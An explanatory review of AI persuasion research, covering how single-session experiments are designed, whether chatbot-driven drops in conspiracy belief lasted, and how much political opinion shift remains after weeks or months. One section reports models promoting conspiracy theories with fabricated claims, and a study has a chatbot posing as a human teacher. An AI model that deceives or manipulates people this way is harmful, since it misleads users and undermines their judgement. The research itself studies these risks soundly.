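# Single-session tests of AI persuasion and the risk of sustained manipulation

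## What does a standard AI persuasion experiment measure?

Research on AI persuasion studies how far a conversation with an AI system can change what a person believes, wants or does. These systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. Campaigns, companies and governments all have reasons to want persuasive AI, and researchers now test for it on a large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Most such tests are single-session experiments, in which each participant talks with the AI once, usually for minutes, and gives an opinion just before and just after. Whether the results carry over to an AI that talks with the same person for months is much harder to establish, and depends on exactly what the short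 experiment measures.

### The usual design

Participants in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first passed a short writing test and read a consent form, which said they might talk with an AI. Each person then drew one political issue at random, rated three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in a text box. A computer randomly assigned people either to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a fixed stance or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversation could last from two to ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same three statements again and was debriefed. The effect is the chatbot group's average final rating minus the control group's.

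Other studies use the same basic design but vary the details. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) allowed six minutes and used a seven-point scale. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) required only three exchanges.

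Random assignment is the main reason these experiments can isolate the effect of a conversation. With enough people, it makes the two groups nearly alike at the start, even in ways the researchers didn't measure. A difference between the groups at the end must then come from the conversation or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

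Most of these teams also preregister their studies, which means they publish a dated plan of their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. This makes it hard to run twenty comparisons and report only the one that gave the desired result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments but not the follow-up survey they ran months later, so readers have a little less protection against selective reporting in the survey.

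### A worked example

An invented experiment measures how 400 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars." Half of them talk with a chatbot that argues for closure, and half with one that discusses cooking. Three months later, the researchers invite everyone back for a follow-up survey, with no new persuasion in between, and 140 people from each group take part. The table gives the average ratings.

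| | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, persuading chatbot | 41 | 55 | – |
| All 200, control | 41 | 43 | – |
| **Effect, everyone** | | **12** | – |
| The 140 who returned, persuading chatbot | 42 | 54 | 50 |
| The 140 who returned, control | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| **Effect, those who returned** | | **10** | **4** |

The immediate effect is 55 − 43 = 12 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale. The persuaded group rose by 14 points, but the effect excludes 2 of them because the control group rose by 2 with no argument.

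To compare this effect with one measured on a seven-point scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers vary. If the ratings in the example have an SD of 30 points, the effect is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 SD. On a topic where people mostly agree, with an SD of 20, the same 12 points would be 0.60 SD. So a larger effect in SD may only mean that opinions varied less to begin with.

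On a question with two answers, percentage points measure the change in the share of people choosing an answer, not movement along a scale. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gives the effect of one openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 SD and also as 21 percentage points on a two-answer policy question. That 21 isn't comparable with the 12 in the example, so it doesn't show that Kalla's chatbot was nearly twice as strong. An average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. Twelve points could mean that everyone shifted by 12, or that one person in five shifted by 60 while the rest didn't change, and these would be very different findings for anyone worried about manipulation.

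The retained share is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect among the same people, which here is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. Dividing by the 12 from the full sample would give 33%, but that figure mixes fading with attrition, the loss of participants between the two measurements. Attrition is usually substantial. Even Walter, which had a good return rate, got only 70.1% of participants back after about a month.

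### Why the control group matters

The follow-up column shows how an experiment without a control group can overstate a conversation's effect. People who had talked with the persuading chatbot scored 50 after three months, 8 points higher than at the start. But the control group also rose by 4 points, perhaps because of a local news story, so only the other 4 points can be attributed to the conversation.

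The measured effect also depends on what the control group does during the session. In Walter's first experiment, the persuading chatbot tried to move people towards the middle position on American support for Ukraine. The control chatbot also discussed Ukraine, but was instructed to make people more confident in the view they already held. Walter reports that the persuading chatbot reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points relative to this control. If the control chatbot succeeded, some of that gap came from control participants becoming more entrenched, so the gap doesn't show how much the persuading chatbot changed people's views. Having the control group chat about an unrelated subject avoids this problem, and still accounts for the effects of time, of talking to a chatbot and of answering the same question twice.

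Walter's second experiment compared an AI, human persuaders and a written text, with no untreated group. All three moved people about 10 percentage points from their starting positions towards the middle. But Walter had excluded everyone who began at the midpoint, and people who give a somewhat careless extreme answer the first time tend to answer nearer the middle the second time, whatever happens in between. Some of the 10-point shift may therefore have occurred without any persuasion.

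### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, out of politeness or a wish to be good subjects. Social scientists call this an experimenter demand effect. A neutral control chat can't remove this error, because it would inflate the second rating in the persuaded group but not in the control group, where nobody has heard an argument.

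The best general evidence suggests that demand effects in survey experiments are small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected. On average, this made no detectable difference to their answers, and offering money for the expected answer had no consistent effect. Part of their explanation is that respondents see only one version of a survey and would have to work out the rest of the design before they could help confirm the hypothesis.

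I would not lean on this too hard for chatbots, one might say, and the reason is simple enough: 

someone who rates a statement, hears ten minutes of argument for it and then meets the same statement again has very little left to reconstruct. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment without any AI persuader, 73% of respondents named effects on political attitudes as one purpose of the study. Guessing the purpose is not the same as playing along, and that study backed its survey answers with YouTube watch histories, donation choices and official turnout records. Most single-session chatbot experiments have only the second rating.

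A later measurement helps distinguish real opinion change from courtesy, where people tell researchers what they want to hear. Walter sent the follow-up from a different researcher account, with a new layout and filler questions, so that people would not connect it with the chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that courtesy cannot easily explain effects that last for months. That seems right for the part of the effect that lasts, but the part that disappears could be either forgetting or courtesy, and this affects the retained share. Suppose 2 of the 10 immediate points in the worked example were courtesy and had disappeared by the follow-up. Then real opinion change fell from 8 points to 4, and people kept 50% of it instead of 40%.

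### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Experimenters tend to use "persuasion" more broadly, for any shift in the ratings, and this broad sense fits their results better. In this sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, so that they cannot properly weigh the reasons.

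An attitude scale can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A chatbot that cites sound traffic statistics and one that makes them up could each produce the 12-point change in the example. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it shifted opinion by about as much as the same model with the ordinary instruction to supply facts (0.73 pp less, a gap that chance could explain). This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The fact-checks by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links with opinion change. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match), so asking participants doesn't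 settle the question either. A chatbot could also manipulate someone with true statements, by playing on their fear or loneliness.

One better check is to reveal what the AI was trying to do and let people choose again. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people pick a book with a chatbot's help, then keep it or swap it for a $1 bonus. The researchers then disclosed the experiment's purpose, named the sponsored products and let people decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the conditions where the chatbot had pushed those products. A second rating on a 0–100 scale, taken before the debriefing, can't show whether people would change their minds once they had this information.

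### What one sitting leaves out

Participants give the second rating minutes after the argument, so without a follow-up it can't show whether any change remains a month later. It also measures only the effect of a first meeting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, whereas much persuasion happens between people who already know and trust each other. Their participants could return for several sessions, but within each study every session dealt with a different issue. Walter likewise lists short, one-off conversations among the limits of the work.

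*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many papers use what people say they intend to do as a stand-in for what they do. Some newer experiments measure behaviour directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recorded whether participants signed petitions, gave away part of their study bonus, or worked through a dull clicking task that earned £0.03 a click for an organization. Unlike moving a slider, these actions take some effort or money, though not much. Measuring behaviour matters because, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note of this earlier work, a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, which makes a large shift in ratings a poor guide to who will act.

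Finally, a standard experiment doesn't measure how many people would choose to have the conversation, because researchers pay participants to have it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment nearly guarantees the first. If only one person in fifty would choose to argue about city traffic with a chatbot, a 12-point effect on those who do averages 0.24 points across the whole population. People who opt in may also respond differently from those who don't. The need to opt in is a reason to be less alarmed about chatbots that argue openly, but it applies less clearly to an AI that people already talk to every day for other reasons.

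### Three questions about time

Worries about slow influence often run together three questions that need different experiments.

Does one effect last? For this, researchers need one conversation and a follow-up with the same people, and the retained share is the answer.

Cumulative influence is change that builds over many conversations, so a follow-up to a single conversation can't detect it. The natural test is to assign some people to one conversation and others to many, then compare the two groups on the same date. A lasting effect need not accumulate, because the fifth conversation may only repeat arguments that had already persuaded people in the first. An effect that fades can still accumulate, since a chatbot that returns to the topic every week might renew the effect before it has gone.

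Relational influence depends on trust, attachment or dependence that forms over time. An experiment to test it should keep the arguments the same and vary whether they come from a chatbot the person has confided in for two months or an unfamiliar one. The relationship might make a single piece of advice far more persuasive, even if the chatbot had never argued for anything before. An eight-week study in which a friendly chatbot also argues every week would test repetition and attachment together, so if opinions moved, researchers couldn't tell which had caused the change.

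## Did the AI-led reduction in conspiracy belief last?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a chatbot's effect can outlast the session. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued with Americans against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

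### The conversation and its immediate effect

Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. The model summarised this in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only participants who described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50. The killing of John F. Kennedy was the most common subject.

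The model then received the person's rating and reasons, with an instruction to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. They exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. The control group, about 40% of participants, had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

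In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Relative to its starting level, belief fell by 21% and 19% in the persuaded groups, and by 1% and 3% in the control groups. The headline figure of 20% is the average fall in belief, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In the first experiment, the persuaded group's average confidence fell from about 84 to about 66, so people were less sure but, on average, still leaned towards belief. In that group, 27.4% ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

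The effects look very large in standard deviations (1.15 and 0.79), partly because excluding everyone whose belief started below 50 kept the standard deviation to about 15 points.

The data behind these 2024 figures contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about unresolved problems in a paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has 2,044 people with complete ratings, down from 2,190 in the paper. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction remained after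 two months, though exact values may shift slightly. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments. That is reassuring because the merging error couldn't have affected data from new participants, but the article gives no follow-up results for those experiments.

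### Why the result was surprising

Many psychologists think people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a wish for control or for feeling special. On this view, evidence should not change their minds, because their beliefs never rested on it. Earlier attempts at correction had done little to challenge this idea. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that found an average effect of only 0.16 SD across 273 results. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher who had no part in the Costello study, said in Science's *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024) that the combination of the effect's size and duration stood out to him.

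Costello and colleagues suspect that earlier corrections failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. Someone who thinks a sound recording proves there was a second gunman won't be persuaded by an article about a bullet's path. GPT-4 Turbo could respond directly to the claim about the recording, and its facts were mostly accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and the other as misleading.

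The researchers also had the model classify the tactics in the transcripts. It labeled 83% of conversations as making extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations, and most as making only moderate efforts to build rapport. The researchers caution that they did not systematically check these labels against human raters.

The 2024 study can't show how much the tailoring contributed, because no group received the same facts in a generic form. Later experiments narrow the explanation a little. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people, and most of the changes did not eliminate the effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the reduction also occurred when participants took the AI for a human, so people probably weren't just deferring to a machine.

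### What the follow-ups establish

The researchers invited people from the first experiment back after ten days and again after two months. Compared with just after the conversation, average belief in the persuaded group had changed by less than one point at ten days and by 0.03 points at two months. The 95% confidence interval for the two-month change (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) is about −2.2 to 2.3 points. At the upper end, people would have regained 2.3 of the original 16.8 points and kept about 86% of the reduction.

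The 86% leaves out any drift in the control group's ratings, so it isn't quite the share of the reduction that lasted. Some drift is likely among people selected for their high ratings, so the researchers also compared the two groups at each date.

About 16% of participants were missing from the ten-day follow-up and about 32% from the two-month one, so attrition matters more for the later result. The losses were nearly equal in the persuaded and control groups, so the argument doesn't seem to have driven many people away. Those who left had also started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. But comparing starting beliefs can't rule out the more worrying possibility that people whom the chatbot had moved only briefly were less willing to come back.

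If everyone missing at two months had returned to their original belief, and the other 68% had kept the full 16.8-point effect, the average effect would be 16.8 × 0.68, or about 11.4 points. That is still large, despite the harsh assumption about the missing participants. Costello and colleagues ran a similar check and got 12.7 points, but they describe the missing participants as 14% of the sample, fewer than were absent from either follow-up.

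Another problem is that participants rated the same sentence on the same scale up to four times. Someone who remembers choosing 60 after the chat may choose 60 again to look consistent, which would preserve the gap between the groups even if their belief had changed. This is more plausible after ten days than after two months. Participants could also have kept answering out of courtesy to the researchers, because the follow-up repeated the original questions without the kind of disguise that Walter used. Neither explanation seems strong enough to account for the whole effect at two months, but the evidence still consists only of survey answers.

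AI-written corrections don't always last this well. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 US election. Some read a short AI-written article about a false election claim before they read a persuasive article promoting it. Their confidence in the claim was then 0.55 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than that of voters who had first read something neutral. A week later the difference was smaller. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues might have lasted better because the dialogues were tailored, while these voters read a standard text about a rumour the researchers had picked. The back-and-forth of a conversation might also explain the difference.

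### Unrelated theories and intended behaviour

People in the first experiment also rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories at every stage. The researchers excluded any that overlapped with the person's own theory, leaving only theories the chatbot hadn't argued against. Ratings for the theories people had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group.

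The difference between the groups was about 6.1 points. After two months it was 5.3 points, or about 88% of the immediate effect. People are unlikely to remember so many separate answers for that long, so in one respect this is better evidence than the main rating. But it's much less precise, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.4 points for the later difference.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments with a total of 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about events in the news. The first, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, took place in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas, the research suggests that one conversation may make people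 less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. If so, people may have learned something about how to judge such theories, which researchers can't detect by having them rate the same sentence again.

There is less evidence on behaviour than on belief. In the second experiment of 2024, persuaded participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with its believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of it, already low, didn't clearly change. The researchers also tried to measure action by asking participants to sign a petition against their theory, written by GPT-4 Turbo. They dropped this measure because only about half of the petitions they checked opposed the theory. Someone who suspected a cover-up about aliens, for example, got a petition demanding more government openness about aliens.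 The researchers ran no follow-up to this experiment, so nobody knows how long the changes in intentions lasted.

### The participants who resisted

Some participants also argued back, which the averages do not show. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own reanalysis of the published transcripts (Brown and colleagues, 2026), which combined statistical modelling with a close reading of how people responded to the chatbot. The reanalysis found that resistance played a central role among those most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, much as they might a gullible person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one participant wrote.

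This fits the original data, in which the estimated effect was only 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4) among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Wardle and colleagues suggest that such conversations may strengthen belief in some resistant participants. Costello and colleagues estimated a reduction in every subgroup they examined, but a subgroup's average belief can fall while some people in it become more convinced.

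The transcripts cover only the chat, so the reanalysis can't show whether a resistant participant reconsidered a week later. But it does weaken the case for using the average reduction in belief to predict the effect on the most committed believers, whom a debunking campaign would most want to reach.

### Chatbots that argue for the conspiracy

In the 2024 study, the chatbot moved people towards the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in both directions, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to make things up, except where marked in the table. The table shows the average change in belief just after the conversation, in points on a 0–100 scale.

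| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. It argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other models could raise belief about as readily as they could lower it, unless the researchers required them to be accurate. None of these experiments had a control group without persuasion, so the researchers relied on earlier studies of the same type, in which control participants' beliefs had barely changed.

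Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because the researchers corrected them right after the second rating. They told participants that the model had misled them, and a new AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during this debriefing and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The main results include no later survey.

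The reductions in belief lasted two months in one study, but the increases in the other may not last as long, even if a chatbot can raise belief as easily as it lowers it. People who look up accurate facts they have learned will often find support for them. Invented facts are more likely to be corrected, and a single correction had a large effect in the debriefing.

That debriefing was also close to the best possible correction, because it came immediately and answered the exact claims the person had just heard. Outside an experiment, a new believer might never see a correction and might find a forum of people who agree. Looking things up may not help much either when the misleading case consists of true statements. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when told to stay accurate, which the researchers attribute to selective facts and missing context. The two-month result therefore makes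 lasting harm from one conversation more plausible, but it provides no estimate of how much of the harm would last.

### One argument, with nothing after it

The 2024 study is good evidence that one factual argument can change what people report believing for at least two months. It isn't evidence about cumulative or relational influence, because participants had no prior relationship with the chatbot and talked to it only once. Average belief was still about 66 after the conversation, so a second conversation could have lowered it much further, but nobody tested this.

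"Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" explains the lasting effect with a psychological theory that opinions last when people have thought through the arguments, and fade when they rest on superficial cues or emotional appeals. This explanation makes it harder to extend the result to manipulation. If it is right, an effect that depends on flattery should wear off faster once the flattery stops, but a chatbot that someone talks to every day can keep flattering them. Even for single arguments, two months without measurable loss may be unusual, since studies of political opinions have generally found that less of the change remains.

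## How much of a political opinion shift remains after weeks or months?

Shifts in political opinion fade much faster than the drop in conspiracy belief did. In three large studies, between a quarter and a little over half of the immediate effect remained about a month after people talked with a chatbot. In a fourth, 14% remained after a median of ten months. These shares are rough because they depend on who took the follow-up survey and how the researchers calculated the remaining effect.

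### About a month later

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a follow-up one month after the first of their three experiments on British political issues. In that experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o had moved opinion by about 9 percentage points relative to the control group, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% of the conversation's effect remained for first chats and 42% for second chats, or between 3 and 4 points. Both the *Science* version and the earlier preprint give these percentages, though some press reports put the share at around half.

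The study mainly tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Of the eight instructions tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Using a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies added 2.3 points for the open models. Using information about the participant added only 0.4. All of these gains were measured right after the chat, and the one-month figures cover only GPT-4o. A technique that adds 2 points right after the chat might add nothing a month later, or it might account for much of the remaining effect.

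Chen and colleagues tested how much of an opinion shift remained after five weeks. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to a persuasive chatbot, a persuasive video or an unrelated video. The chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. In the persuasive video, a male teacher spoke for three minutes about his undocumented students who couldn't afford college.

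The researchers averaged three questions about immigrants and public benefits, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points at first and by 0.206 after five weeks, or 57% of the original effect. The video had almost the same effect, raising support by 0.349 points at first and by 0.196 after five weeks (56%). Having the chatbot pose as Nicole made no detectable difference at either date. The study therefore gives no sign that the effect of a conversation with an AI lasts better than that of a good video.

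The same experiment gives lower figures when the researchers counted only whether people supported each policy. By that measure, the chatbot's effect on the tuition question fell from 15.5 percentage points to 6.9, so 45% of it remained. For the other two questions, 37% and 45% remained. (In their discussion, Chen and colleagues describe the tuition effect as falling from roughly 13 points to 5, which doesn't match their detailed results.) The figures may be lower because a chatbot can move someone from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", and a small slide back then erases the change in the yes-or-no count even though the person still views the policy more favorably than before. The difference could also be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 0.206 alone allows a remaining share of anywhere from about 39% to 74%.

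The 57% figure also compares different groups of people. The immediate effect includes everyone, but the later effect includes only the 3,412 people (66%) who completed the follow-up, so 57% isn't quite the share of the effect that lasted. If the people who returned had been easier to persuade in the first place, 57% is too high. On the pessimistic assumption that everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original opinion, about 37% of the effect would remain.

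The follow-up also ran at an unusual time, from 22 to 27 January 2025, just after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when immigration was getting heavy news coverage. The control group accounts for any general swing in opinion, but it can't show whether more of the chatbot's effect would have lasted through five quieter weeks.

### The US election experiment

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's support for presidential candidates, which they hold more firmly than a view on tuition fees. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

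Afterwards, the two groups were about 3 points apart on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates. The chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so this gap combines both effects, and the effect of each chatbot was smaller. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people moved further, shifting 4.6 to 5.2 points from their starting positions towards the chatbot's candidate. They moved only 0.4 to 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. Only the American experiment had a follow-up.

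That follow-up took place more than a month later, and 84% of participants returned. The researchers used each person's change during the conversation to predict that person's change between the start and the follow-up. The slope was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), meaning that each additional 10 points of change during the conversation predicted 3.4 points of change at the follow-up. The usual summary, that about a third of the effect remained, comes from this slope rather than from a comparison of the two groups. The slope fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who hadn't returned had gone back to their original preference.

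A direct comparison of the two groups, the method in the earlier worked example, gives a remainder of 26%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They had expected this difficulty because a 3-point effect that shrinks by two-thirds is only 1 point, and the sample was too small to detect 1 point reliably. They simulated 400 scenarios in which some of the effect survived. A group comparison detected the surviving effect in 41% of them, compared with 85% for the slope.

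The slope's extra power depends on the assumption that the chatbot caused every change in ratings during the conversation, as it did in the simulations. Real people also move a slider carelessly, and those movements won't reappear a month later, which would make the slope too low. Others may change their minds because the survey made them think about the election, and if that change lasts, the slope includes it as lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues argue that outside influences are unlikely to matter much, since only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. That is a fair answer to concerns about the news, but it doesn't address careless ratings or changes of mind prompted by the survey.

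The figures for voting intentions show that a single group comparison can't settle much in a sample of this size. Just after the chat, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris differed by 3.1 percentage points between the two groups. At follow-up it differed by 3.0 points, so nearly all of that effect seemed to last. For the share who said they would vote for Trump, the difference went from 2.2 points to 0.04, so almost none did. Both results may well be mostly noise, since each follow-up estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and there is no obvious reason why an argument would last for one candidate and not the other among the same people answering the same question. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate of how much of the shift remained in the American experiment, but the difference between that and the 36% to 42% in Britain is not reliable.

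### Ten months later

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinion further than every group, beating the survey workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6. The debaters had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

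Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments (69% of the original participants) rated the same proposals again. This was about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. Among people who returned, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of the original effect), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (5%).

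The data don't show that AI's persuasive effect lasts better than that of humans. The confidence interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they may have kept none of their initial effect or as much as a quarter. AI's interval, from 0.4 to 3.3 points, allows anything from 3% to 26%. The researchers claim only that AI retained at least as large a share as the humans did. They have stronger evidence that AI's remaining effect was still larger in absolute terms, by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). AI could have kept a lead without retaining a larger share, because it moved people further to begin with. If both had kept 14%, AI would still have led by about 0.8 points.

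Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster. Long, rapid messages leave people less chance to think of objections, which should make the change in opinion less stable. They found no sign of faster fading, but the intervals are so wide that they could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

### The results side by side

The table gives the main estimates. In the first two rows, the follow-up figures in points are the immediate effect multiplied by the retained share.

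| Study and persuader | Immediate effect | Follow-up | Effect at follow-up | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 9 pp | 1 month | 3–4 pp | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US, rival chatbots | 3 pp between groups | over 1 month | 0.8–1.0 pp | 26–34% |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | 0.363 scale points | 5 weeks | 0.206 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, video of a teacher | 0.349 scale points | 5 weeks | 0.196 | 56% |
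| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | 12.9 pp | 5–10 months | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, humans | 7.3 pp | 5–10 months | 0.4 pp | 5% |

The immediate effects in the column can't be compared directly, because a scale point in the immigration study is one step out of four, while the American election figure is the difference between two groups of persuaded people. The retained shares are easier to compare because the units cancel out, although the immigration study's share would be closer to 40% if it were calculated from the yes-or-no answers.

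### Why the shares differ

The length of the wait is the most obvious explanation, but the effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If 40% of it remained after one month, as in the first British study, and people lost the same proportion every month after that, 16% would remain after two months and about 0.01% after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found 14%, with a confidence interval that goes down to about 3%. A large part of the shift seems to disappear within weeks and the rest to fade slowly.

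That pattern comes from combining studies that used different models and participants. None of the four large studies surveyed the same people at both one month and ten months. Some of the early loss may also have occurred because participants at first overstated their agreement out of politeness and later stopped doing so.

How much of a shift remains surely depends on the topic, but these studies don't show how. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points for the tuition policy, 12.5 for keeping the federal minimum wage unchanged, and 6 for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. This was the only experiment that could have shown whether shifts last better on some issues than on others, but it measured only the immediate effect, with no follow-up.

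Strong prior opinions could make a shift fade faster or last longer. People with firm views are hard to move and have friends, habits and loyalties to pull them back, while people who have barely thought about an issue move easily but may have little reason to remember their new position. The American election study comes closest to testing firm opinions, since people's preferences before the chat predicted their preferences afterwards almost perfectly. Its immediate effect was small, but the share that remained wasn't far below the British figure for ordinary policy issues. This thin evidence suggests more clearly that firm opinions reduce the initial shift than that they make it fade faster.

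Competing messages might also help explain why political shifts faded and the drop in conspiracy belief didn't. Voters hear the other side every day during an election, while few people hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory they have begun to doubt. But Lin and colleagues found no clear sign that participants who reported closely following news about the candidates lost more of their shift. Participants who recalled something from the conversation may have kept more of theirs, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

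Conversation can't explain the contrast with conspiracy beliefs either, because the political chatbots also responded to what people wrote. One possible reason is that the conspiracy chatbot rebutted the specific evidence behind each belief, while a political opinion may rest on values that don't depend on any one fact. That guess seems sensible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of conversation and following them for the same length of time.

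Attrition adds uncertainty because it could bias the result in either direction. People who felt misled might refuse to return, which would make the effect look more durable than it was. It would look less durable if the most politically engaged were more likely to return and quicker to revert, as they might be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found similar return rates for people who had talked with AI and with humans, and AI's lead remained after they checked for uneven losses. Those checks support the comparison between AI and humans more than they support the estimate that AI's retained share was 14%. If the 31% who did not return had all reverted completely, that share would be about 10%.

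### How an effect can be significant and mostly gone

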